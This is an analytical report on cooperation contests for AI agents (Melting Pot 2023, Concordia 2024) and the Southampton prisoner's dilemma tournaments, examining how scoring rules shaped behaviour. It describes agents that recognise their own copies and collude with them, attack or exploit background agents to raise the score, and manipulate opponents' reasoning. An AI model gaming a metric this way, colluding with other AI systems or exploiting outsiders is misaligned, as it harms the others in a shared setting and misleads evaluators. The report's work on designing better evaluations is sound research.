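The organisers designed the contest for agents that learn, and gave every team a reinforcement-learning baseline to start from. The winning team, Marlshmallows, instead wrote rules by hand for its agents to follow in each game, and repeatedly adjusted them after watching how the agents did in the scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues think that this approach worked well because the games' rules are fairly intuitive, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

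The winner, Marlshmallows, used rules for Clean Up that let its agents divide the work afresh in each episode, however many were present. The agents began each episode by walking to the west wall and standing side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. A cleaner switched to picking apples if it saw no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players were already in the water. It went back to cleaning when it saw no apples for three steps.

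Another team, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand and had its agents line up and count themselves. If there were two, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. If there were three, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate.

These solutions divide up work well, but they depend on agents recognising their teammates, and an agent that can do that can also treat everyone else differently. The contest banned direct communication between agents but allowed them to signal through their actions. In Territory, the winner's agents opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they took it to be a background agent. The winner's agents later broke through walls to reach areas that background agents had claimed, and tried to get background agents within range of their weapon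 while staying out of range themselves.

Other teams wrote that they wanted to discriminate in this way too. Team rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in Prisoner's Dilemma but to "weakly cooperate or even strongly defect" with background agents. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, also believed the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal agents and defect on the others. It couldn't find a reliable way to distinguish the two groups using the images the agents see, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate, because that gave a higher mean focal return than defecting.

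The team behind the rookie entry trained its agents on the sum of their own rewards, a form of prosocial training that most people would call cooperative. However, the sum covered only the agents in the training group, so the objective gave no weight to a stranger's reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team planned for its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they wouldn't attack one another. The plan failed because the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, a mistake it discovered on the last day.

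### The effect on background agents

Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones. The problem was particularly severe for the hand-written entries.

In one recorded case from Territory, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then split the territory. This was efficient teamwork as measured by focal return, because the two focal agents had more walls to claim and the return the background agent lost by dying didn't count. How bad such behaviour is depends partly on the victim. Two of the four public Territory scenarios contained bots that attack, and killing one of those may be self-defence, but the other two contained bots that do nothing.

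A case from Clean Up is harder to judge. The background agents were programmed to return a favour, so they would clean the river if a focal agent started cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned just enough to set the background agents to work, and then switched to eating apples full time. The organisers describe this as coordination within the group that isn't necessarily antisocial. The group's total could be high under this arrangement, since somebody has to clean and extra cleaners may add nothing. But a person treated like the background agents would probably stop cleaning.

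A low background return doesn't prove harm by itself, because some bots earn little whoever they play with. The low returns are stronger evidence when combined with the recordings and the teams' own descriptions of their aims.

### Winning on a few games

The top two teams excelled in some of the four games and did very badly in others. They could still win because the scale has no upper limit. For example, an entry that scores 3 in one game and 0.8 in the other three, which is worse than the best baseline, averages 1.35 and would beat an entry that scores 1.2 in all four.

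The winner's weakest game was Prisoner's Dilemma, where Trivedi and colleagues rated its ability lowest among the eight entries they studied closely. Its agents preferred to collect red tokens, which stand for defection, and collected green ones only when they saw no red. This is a poor policy even for focal return, because focal agents that defect on one another all lose. Half of the public scenarios for this game also contained bots that cooperate until someone defects on them too often, then retaliate for the rest of the episode. So focal return probably did penalise selfish play in this game, but the penalty disappeared when the organisers averaged the four games.

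A team near the bottom of the ranking was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers also tested how well they could predict each entry's score in a scenario from a few facts about the scenario: which game it used, whether the focal agents were residents or visitors, and whether it called for defence or flexibility. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, always guessing an entry's overall average gave a mean squared error of about 0.055 across the eight entries. A statistical model of the entries' abilities reduced this to about 0.026, and a standard machine-learning predictor reduced it to about 0.013. (These are averages of the entries' individual results; the averages printed with those results are somewhat lower.) An entry's performance evidently depended a great deal on the type of scenario, which a single average hides.

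### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

1. Hand-written agents fitted the focal objective more closely than trained ones. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not planned for people who would program it in.
2. Ranking teams on each game separately would have stopped them from winning by excelling at only a few. The final scenarios may also have been more similar to the public ones than intended, so future contests should vary them more.
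3. Using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

Separate rankings for each game would help with uneven performance but would not protect the background agent in Territory, because killing it raises focal return within that game too. Protecting it requires a score that accounts for what happens to background agents. Publishing their returns next to the main ranking might not be enough, since *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* shows that teams designed their agents around the score that decided the prize.

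These lessons informed the Concordia contest that Smith and colleagues later reported on.

### Did the leaders avoid cooperation?

In 2025, Tešić and colleagues, several of whom had helped to write the contest report, reanalysed the final scores to find out which cooperative abilities each entry had. The organisers had given each of the 51 scenarios 16 yes-or-no labels for the demands it places on agents, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. An entry probably has an ability such as reciprocity if it does well in scenarios that need it, and probably lacks it if its score drops sharply in them.

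The analysis keeps seven of the 16 labels. For each entry, it estimates an ability between 0 and 1 for each label, plus one number called the base chance. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per label. Each factor is the entry's ability if the label applies to the scenario, and the base chance otherwise. Because the factors are multiplied, a strong ability can't make up for a missing one.

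In the formula, the base chance is 0.837 for one entry from the winning team and 0.806 for one from Team 4, which ranked lower. In a scenario with none of the seven labels, the prediction for the winning team's entry is therefore 0.837 to the seventh power, or about 0.29.

| Labels that apply | Winning team | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

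The winning team's entry did very well as a visitor but badly where the scenario called for reciprocity, while Team 4's entry did well at reciprocity but badly as a visitor. Tešić and colleagues found similarly mixed results across more entries. Some lower-ranked entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions than some higher-ranked ones, while the top entries had higher base chances. They concluded that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't require prosocial abilities.

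The predictions were moderately accurate. For most entries, they were better than guessing the entry's average score, though two black-box predictors did slightly better still. The labels predicted very little for several entries, so the published ability profiles cover only entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

The test was also easier than it sounds. The researchers averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, giving 16 data points per scenario, and fitted the model to 653 of an entry's 816 points. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, some scenarios must have had points in both the fitting and test sets. The result therefore shows that the model can predict further episodes of familiar scenarios, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict new ones.

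### Testing the explanation

There are some problems with the conclusion that the leaders won where cooperation wasn't needed.

The base chance isn't a clean measure of performance in such scenarios, because it appears in the formula once for every label that doesn't apply. Most labels apply to few scenarios, and in a scenario with one label, six of the seven factors are the base chance. An entry that scores well in nearly every scenario will therefore get a high base chance, as the high-scoring entries did. The low reciprocity estimates are more informative, because they show that the winning team's advantage did not extend to every kind of scenario.

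Another problem is how the seven labels were chosen. Three of the original 16 duplicated others. Tešić and colleagues removed six more because scores were not lower when those labels applied, and they reasonably expected a real demand to make a scenario harder. As a result, a scenario with only removed labels counts as having no prosocial demands. "Resident" was one of the removed labels, yet resident scenarios are often where the focal agents most need to cooperate with one another. The leaders may have done well in some of these scenarios by cooperating well within their own group.

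The model also leaves out which game a scenario belongs to. If Territory scenarios rarely have any of the seven labels, a team that had mastered Territory would appear to be good at scenarios without prosocial demands. This could matter a good deal, because Clean Up and Territory were among the most informative features in the organisers' own predictor. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sparse and that they did not model the games, and mention general competence as another possible reason for the leaders' high base chances.

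Finally, the model estimates abilities from focal return, so a visitor that earns a lot by exploiting cooperative residents gets a high visitor ability. For example, a free rider visiting three contributors in the public goods game would get a higher estimate than a visitor who contributed. The analysis doesn't include background returns, so it can't distinguish high-scoring agents that helped the others from those that exploited them.

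The contest's problems could have come from teams tuning their agents to familiar scenarios, labels that describe the scenarios badly, or the metric itself. The evidence is more informative about some of these explanations than others.

Teams could plausibly have tuned their agents to familiar scenarios. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told them that the practice and final scenarios came from the same distribution. The 12 practice scenarios made up nearly a quarter of the final test, and teams could adjust their agents using their scores on them. But the winner also did well on scenarios it had never been scored on. Only a test with different kinds of background agents could show how much its success depended on the similarity between the practice and final scenarios. The contest never tested agents on an unfamiliar game, where rules written for its four games would have failed.

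Poor labels could distort the 2025 analysis, but they can't explain the recordings or the low background returns, since neither depends on the labels.

The case against the metric is the most direct. Two teams wrote that their ideal agent would cooperate with focal agents and defect on background agents, and the winner programmed its agents to tell the two groups apart and attack the background agents. That plan makes sense only if the score counts focal returns and ignores background returns. It is unclear how much the metric contributed to the final ranking. One could estimate this by rescoring the same episodes with background returns included, which would keep the agents, scenarios and labels fixed.

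### The Southampton entries of 2004

Contestants had used teammate recognition to exploit a scoring rule before. In 2004, organisers recreated a famous 1980s tournament in which computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. The original winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. In the new tournament, the single program with the highest total would again win, but the organisers invited people to enter more than one program.

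A team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that worked together. Lewis (2004), in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, the university's announcement, called this a way for agents to "collude, rather than compete". Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* that each program opened with a secret sequence of moves. If it recognised its opponent as an ordinary teammate, both cooperated from then on. If the opponent was the team's leader, the ordinary member kept cooperating while the leader defected. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders.

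Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all, although a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) gave the number as 60. Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the total field at 223. Southampton programs took the top three places in the standard league. The winner scored 117,057 points, and the best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611.

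The sacrifice made sense only because the organisers picked the winner by individual score. In a game of 200 rounds, two teammates who cooperate get 600 points each. If one lets the other exploit it, the exploiter gets 1,000 and the other gets nothing, so the pair's total falls from 1,200 to 1,000. Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a blog post from October 2004, reports that tit-for-tat apparently still scored higher than the average Southampton program. A ranking by team average would have given Southampton no reason to sacrifice any of its programs. A commenter on *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) objected that the result had little relevance to real life, because extra entries required no resources, whereas even sacrificial soldiers use them up.

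Focal per-capita return is a team average, so it removes the incentive to sacrifice many agents for one. It also removes a motive for spite. Southampton's ordinary members defected on outsiders partly to lower the scores of their leader's rivals. In the Melting Pot contest, the background agents weren't competing for the prize, so lowering their returns helped only if it raised the focal agents' own. But under both scoring rules, teams were still free to recognise their own agents and take what they could from everyone else.

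Simulations by Rogers and colleagues show the harm to outsiders. In their noisy version of the game, one move in ten came out wrong. With 18 ordinary strategies and no team, the best strategy averaged 2.410 points per round. When they added a leader and four members, the leader averaged 2.568 and the members about 2.29, while the same outsider, still the best of the 18, averaged only 2.218. In this version, the members' sacrifice didn't leave them worse off. Noise kept breaking up cooperation between other players, but teammates who had recognised each other ignored the errors and kept cooperating.

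Changing the format did not reliably stop such teams. The 2005 tournament limited each institution to 20 programs, but Southampton won the noisy league again, and a group entered by Slany and Kienreich won the standard one. Other researchers suggested removing the lowest scorer after each round to eliminate sacrificial members quickly. When Rogers and colleagues tried this in noisy simulations, removing whoever had the lowest total so far, teams of three or more won every time. Their members scored too well to be removed and made up a growing share of the remaining players.

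Banning recognition would also be hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich, who came second in the 2005 tournament's league for single entries, initially suspected the winner of having secret helpers, because two low-scoring programs seemed to give in to it after a particular opening sequence. But the same programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no helpers, so the pair concluded that they were probably mistaken. An organiser who saw Melting Pot agents line up along a wall would have similar difficulty judging their purpose, because agents use the same manoeuvre to divide up the cleaning and to work out whom to exploit.

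## Can a test be built in which an agent's own return measures cooperation?

The Southampton programs and the 2023 contestants did what their scoring rules rewarded. An organiser who wants a different result can change the score, or keep scoring each agent by its own return and choose settings in which only cooperation earns a high return.

In a simple enough game, the rules can be set so that an agent's own return measures exactly how often it cooperates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one extra point whatever the other does. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that player 2 points, a lone defector ends with 1 point and its partner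 with 2. Cooperating then always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1, so ranking agents by their own returns is the same as ranking them by how often they cooperate. Any payment above 1 point also makes cooperating the better choice.

Few real situations come with an enforceable contract of this kind. The Concordia contest's organisers looked for the same property in open-ended situations described in text, where an agent should do well if and only if it finds and takes opportunities for mutual gain.

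### The Concordia contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ran the contest in late 2024, and Smith and colleagues published the results at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. Agents in Concordia act by writing. Each one reads a description of its surroundings and writes what it wants to do or say, and a program called the game master decides what happens as a result. The contest had five substrates:

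| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages |
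| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own villagers |

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code that prepares the model's input, stores memories and does calculations. This prevented teams with more money from winning with a better model. It also limits the results to what scaffolding could get out of one small model in 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

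Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios, with one scored submission a day. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with different times, places, co-players and numbers of players. They gave each agent a character whose life story its designers had never seen. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. As in Melting Pot, the focal agents were residents in some scenarios and visitors in others.

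### A strike with numbers

The labour substrate links individual and group interest through a threshold. If enough workers strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each striker loses a day's pay.

In this invented example, five workers earn 1 coin a day for four days. If at least three of them strike on the first day, the boss raises pay to 3 coins a day for the other three days. All five work on those three days whether or not they get the raise.

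| Strikers on day 1 | Each striker | Each non-striker | Total for the workers | Share who strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 20 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 47 | 60% |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 46 | 80% |
| 5 | 9 | – | 45 | 100% |

A visitor's own return is a good measure of cooperation when its four co-players are two committed strikers and two workers who never strike. The visitor earns 9 if it strikes, because the strike then succeeds, and 4 if it works, because the strike then fails. A resident scenario can have the same property, because three focal agents that strike alongside two workers who never do will earn 9 each instead of 4.

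However, the visitor's own return measures cooperation only when exactly two of its co-players are committed strikers. With a third, the strike succeeds without the visitor, which earns 10 by working and 9 by striking, so free riding gets the higher score. With fewer than two, the strike fails even if the visitor joins, and joining costs it a coin.

Letting agents talk and play over several days, as they did in the contest, can restore the incentive to cooperate. If the other workers will strike only when they trust the visitor to join them, the visitor has to persuade them. It also has a reason to keep its word if they abandon the strike after it breaks it. Whether the scenario measures cooperation therefore depends on how the background workers react, and the designers have to get those reactions right for each of the 14 hidden scenarios.

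### Two descriptions of the score

Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In the main text, it is the proportion of players in the scenario who follow jointly cooperative strategies. In the appendix, it comes from individual returns, which a language model assigned based on what happened in the game. They justify using individual returns by arguing that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well, and that defecting might benefit an agent at first but "typically" lowered its return in the end.

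The public announcements differed in a similar way. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* promised to score entrants on how skilfully their agents cooperated, especially with new co-players, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation promised a ranking by average returns.

The two scores are interchangeable only if the scenario has the property the designers wanted. When the visitor's vote decides the strike, joining raises the proportion of agents on strike from 40% to 60% and the visitor's return from 4 coins to 9. When four others are already striking, joining raises the proportion from 80% to 100% but lowers the visitor's return from 10 coins to 9. Scoring every scenario both ways would therefore be a simple check on whether an agent's own return measures cooperation in it.

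The proportion of cooperators isn't a measure of group welfare either. In the invented strike, the workers earn the most in total when exactly three of them strike, but the proportion keeps rising until all five do. If only two strike, they achieve nothing, yet the proportion is still 40%, unless "jointly cooperative" is meant to exclude failed strikes. A visitor who free-rides on four strikers scores 80% for what the others did.

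### What the agents achieved

Smith and colleagues rescaled each agent's score so that 0 was the theoretical minimum for the scenario and 1 was the theoretical maximum. Unlike the scale used in 2023, this one had an upper limit. The mean score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Agents averaged above 0.5 in several scenarios and nearly 0.9 in one.

The score of 0.426 is not the fraction of opportunities for cooperation that agents took. If the maximum is the most that one player can earn, in the invented strike it is the free rider's 10 coins, and the minimum is a failed striker's 3. A worker in a successful strike would score 6/7, or about 0.86, and a worker in a group that never tried would score about 0.14. The ceiling could be even lower in haggling. If a buyer and a seller divide a fixed gain and each is scored from 0 for getting none of it to 1 for getting all of it, their average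 score can't exceed 0.5, however well they cooperate.

A comparison with a baseline avoids this difficulty. Only five of the 25 submissions did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent", and most did about as well or significantly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers' results post from March 2025, puts the number of submissions that beat the highest baseline at 15. The figures are compatible because the rational agent came 16th in the main ranking and many of the agents above it had only a small lead.

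Before the contest, Smith and colleagues also labelled scenarios with the skills they expected agents to need. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means noticing and punishing players who break the norms.

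Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the contest tested the intended skills. That is plausible, but with only five substrates it is hard to separate a skill from the game that requires it. They label only Pub Coordination as requiring coordination, and every substrate except Haggling as requiring persuasion. A low score for "coordination" could therefore mean only that it was hard to get near the theoretical maximum in Pub Coordination. A further model, which estimated each agent's abilities, included the substrates and predicted scores better than a constant guess overall, but worse for some agents.

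Smith and colleagues found some direct evidence that own return tracked cooperation. They had a language model rate the agents' recorded behaviour on traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency, and agents with better ratings tended to have higher returns. But the model could misinterpret what it read. In one haggling game, a seller, Maeve, says that she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. The generated summary praises her flexibility and "pragmatic agreement". She may have been bluffing about what she paid, glad to be rid of the apples, or losing money on every sale, and only in the last case did the deal leave her worse off.

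### Who won

Returns from different scenarios were hard to compare, so Smith and colleagues ranked agents mainly by Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with a lead of *d* points has an expected result of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The top agent in the first round had a rating of 1,588 and the fourth had 1,564, which gives an expected result of about 0.53, hardly better than a coin toss. Even against the rational agent, on 1,477, the leader's expected result was only about 0.65.

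Because the gaps were so small, they also tried voting rules, which treat results as ballots that rank the agents. Copeland's method counts how many other agents each agent beats in head-to-head majorities. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities one at a time, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that would create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Iterative maximal lotteries finds an agent, or a random mixture of agents, that no other agent beats on average, then removes the winners and repeats. These are the positions of the agents that reached the final:

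| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

Smith and colleagues refer to five finalists in some places and six in others. Both numbers are right in a sense, because the final had five contestants plus the organisers' rational agent. The foundation's post lists the five contestants as three winners and two honourable mentions. In the first round, the eventual winner was fourth by Elo and joint second by Copeland's method, so the remark in the appendix that it was never in the top five during that round is wrong.

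In the final, the contestants' agents met one another as well as the organisers' background players. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit, and it ranked first by all four methods. The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It fell to last place by Elo, behind the baseline, and to fourth by the voting rules. Its first-round score had evidently depended on which co-players it met.

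Like any relative ranking, Elo also gives agents a reason to harm the rivals they meet. Several participants complained that the ratings didn't always match their intuitions about cooperation. One team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated plans in altered form.

Two teams tried to detect copies of their own agent, a method that had worked in 2023. Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any, and Secret AIgent cooperated with agents it took to be its clones. They finished 23rd and 20th of 26 by Elo. These low rankings are mildly encouraging, although an agent running on a small language model may have been bad at recognising its copies.

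### What selection leaves unanswered

Labelling the cooperative choices in advance spares designers from comparing one player's welfare with another's. In the strike, they can simply count strikers.

But labelling the choices moves the value judgement to an earlier stage. In the invented strike, the boss pays each worker 2 extra coins a day, so striking counts as cooperative only if one has already left the boss out of the group. If the group includes the boss, the wage rise is a transfer and everyone loses some production to the strike. Designers who disagree about whom to include will label the same action differently, and data from the contest can't settle their disagreement. Labelling does at least make the judgement visible before the results are in, unlike a welfare measure that researchers choose afterwards.

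Selecting only scenarios that favour cooperation also makes a test less realistic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they designed only "most" of the combinations of substrate and co-players to favour cooperation. They deliberately added some uncooperative co-players to the final test to see whether agents would recognise that they had nothing to gain from them, and they write that the scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent can raise its return by taking those opportunities, so its return doesn't measure cooperation alone. Removing those opportunities would make the score easier to interpret, but the test would be less like the settings where people will use these agents.

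Even when a game adds incentives to cooperate, an agent may still maximize its own return by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues study four mechanisms: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' past behaviour, letting them delegate their choice to a mediator with a public plan, and contracts. They prove that if an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism allows an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. But worse equilibria can remain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, and an agent that meets such a partner gains nothing by cooperating. Only some kinds of contract can rule out the worse outcomes.

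Experiments by Tewolde and colleagues also show that a score from favourable settings reveals little about behaviour elsewhere. Six recent language models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas but cooperated far more when a mechanism made cooperation worthwhile. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition also produced cooperation, but it fell sharply when partners varied. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation under the mechanisms increased.

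The models usually justified their choices by self-interest, at least in part. A high score in these games is therefore good evidence that a model can work out when cooperation is in its interest, but not that it will cooperate otherwise. That may be enough for someone who plans to use agents under similar contracts. In less controlled settings, the choice of model could matter a good deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses 38 games, warns that models from different providers may be interchangeable in auctions but produce different welfare in negotiations or when they manage a shared resource.

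### Reporting several properties at once

A designer who can't find settings where one number is enough can test an agent with several kinds of partner and report each result separately. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, proposed three measures for two-player games. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average return of the first player when it uses strategy X and the second uses Y, and S₂(X, Y) the average return of the second player. C stands for always cooperating and D for always defecting. The measures are:

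- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), the return that an agent gets with a copy of itself.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), how much better or worse it does against a defector than another defector would.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), how much its partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting.

They used these to test a strategy called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). In training, amTFT learns one policy that maximizes the sum of both players' rewards and another that maximizes only its own reward. It starts each game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from that policy, amTFT estimates how much the partner gained and adds the amount to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, amTFT plays the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

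In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. Grim is a version of grim trigger that treats any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection. The results in Coins were as follows.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
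| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Each measure on its own favours a different strategy. SelfMatch favours always cooperating, although a partner gains 41 points by defecting against that strategy. Safety favours defection, and only IncentC ranks amTFT first. The pattern was the same in a version of Pong where a player gains one point for scoring and the other loses two.

Collective return would have hidden part of this. The table implies that an unconditional cooperator gets −56 against a defector, while the defector gets 109. Their total of 53 is far above the total of 4 for two defectors, even though the cooperator gets 58 points less than it would have by defecting.

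The three measures would also expose the trick from the earlier contests. An agent that recognised its copies and cooperated only with them could have a SelfMatch of about 68 and a Safety of 0, each as good as the best in the table. But its IncentC would be about −58, because it would treat a cooperative outsider exactly as a defector would.

Grim's low SelfMatch shows the risk of labeling actions as cooperative in advance. Two copies of Grim both start out cooperating, but each treats any unexpected move as a defection, even though an agent can collect its own coins in many harmless ways. The amTFT strategy avoids this problem by classifying its partner's moves by their effect on returns.

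These measures have limits. Safety and IncentC use fixed partners, and a partner that learns might find a way to cheat that the standard defector doesn't use. Lerer and Peysakhovich checked this in Coins by training a selfish learner against each strategy. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with amTFT, which left both players better off. The measures also depend on a prior definition of cooperation, here the policies with the highest total return. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider this definition natural in symmetric games but not always elsewhere, and suggest a different objective where fairness or social norms matter. No strategy in the table is best on all three measures, so a contest would have to set weights or minimum standards to pick a winner.

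A similar approach works for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues built three two-player games to test whether agents pursue their own objective, cooperate, and resist exploitation (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025). In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B so that models couldn't just recall the famous game. Models trained only on their own reward became greedy in all three games and could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too willing to cooperate.

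Piche and colleagues then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done well and discourages them when it has done badly. These agents achieved higher collective returns and punished greedy partners. A new opponent that trained against one of them for its own reward did not learn to exploit it, and moved towards cooperation instead.

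## Do rankings of agents change when the metric changes?

Researchers can test whether the metric changes the rankings in two easily confused ways. They can rescore the trained agents by calculating a different metric from the games already played, or they can change the reward and retrain the agents.

Rescoring leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged, so any change in their ranking comes from the metric alone. However, it can't show which agent would have won if designers had known about the new metric in advance, since they would probably have built different agents. Retraining shows what agents learn from a reward. But if the researcher also scores each agent by the reward it trained on, a new ranking could come from changes in behaviour, changes in scoring, or both.

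Comparing focal with background return in Melting Pot was rescoring, and so was applying voting rules to the Concordia results. Prosocial training was retraining.

### Tit-for-tat by points and by wins

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the original version of the tournament that Southampton's programs won in 2004. Fourteen submitted programs and one that chose at random played 200-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves. Tit-for-tat won on total points, although it can never outscore its partner in a match because it defects only in reply to a defection.

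Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the same programs by the number of matches they won, as most sports leagues do. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to last, with no wins. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.10, where 1 means identical and −1 means exactly reversed, so a program's place in one ranking barely predicted its place in the other. Rapoport and colleagues name the program Feld as the leader with 12 wins, but their table of match scores gives 12 to Joss and 10 to Feld. This error doesn't affect the correlation, which they calculated from the correct ranks.

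The match scores also allow a comparison closer to the subject here, between a program's own return and the collective return of the pairs it played in. These are the averages per match for six of the programs, calculated from the published scores:

| Program | Own points | Partner's points | Average of the two | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504.5 | 506.5 | 505.5 | 0 |
| T&C | 500.5 | 453.5 | 477.0 | 11 |
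| Nydegger | 485.9 | 514.3 | 500.1 | 1 |
| S&R | 477.7 | 424.0 | 450.9 | 10 |
| Joss | 304.3 | 287.3 | 295.8 | 12 |
| Random | 276.3 | 523.9 | 400.1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat also comes first on collective return. Over all 15 programs, the rank correlation between a program's own points and the pair's average is about 0.89. Individual and collective return therefore rank the programs in nearly the same order in this tournament, while the ranking by matches won disagrees with both. Joss, a version of tit-for-tat that occasionally defects on a cooperating partner, wins the most matches but comes last on collective return. Its defections won it the match against tit-for-tat by 230–225, but two steady cooperators would have scored 600 each.

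The agreement between the two rankings depends on which other programs were playing. Most of the high-scoring programs retaliated, so a program that exploited them lost more points than it gained. The random program did not retaliate, so its partners could exploit it, and they earned more than any other program's partners. It ranks last on its own points but ninth on collective return. The two rankings would have differed more in a field full of such programs.

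Rapoport and colleagues repeated their comparison for the 2004 tournament that the Southampton team exploited and found a correlation of −0.45 between points and wins, so programs that won more matches tended to have lower point totals. The Southampton entries may be part of the reason, because always defecting against outsiders almost guarantees at least a draw in each match but earns few points.

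### Changing the format, the payoffs or the field

Tit-for-tat's first place also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the top scorer of each group to a final, again decided by points. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. T&C won 30.0% and S&R won 24.8%.

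The margins in those finals were tiny. T&C and S&R cooperate with a friendly partner until the last two rounds and then defect. Against tit-for-tat, each scores 600 points: 594 from 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, 5 from the first defection and 1 from the last round. Tit-for-tat scores 595. In a final between S&R, tit-for-tat and Nydegger, with each program also playing its own copy, S&R wins by 1,796 points to 1,795 for each of the others. The more modest conclusion that one tournament can't establish a general winner seems right, because a one-point margin is weak evidence that S&R is the better way to handle a prisoner's dilemma.

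How much such a trick gains depends on the size of the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suspected that tit-for-tat would lose if a lone defector got 200 points and its victim lost 200, while each player gained 1 for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection. The same moves would then give T&C 397 points and tit-for-tat −3. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma and agents would still be ranked by total points, but the gap between the two would grow from 5 points to 400.

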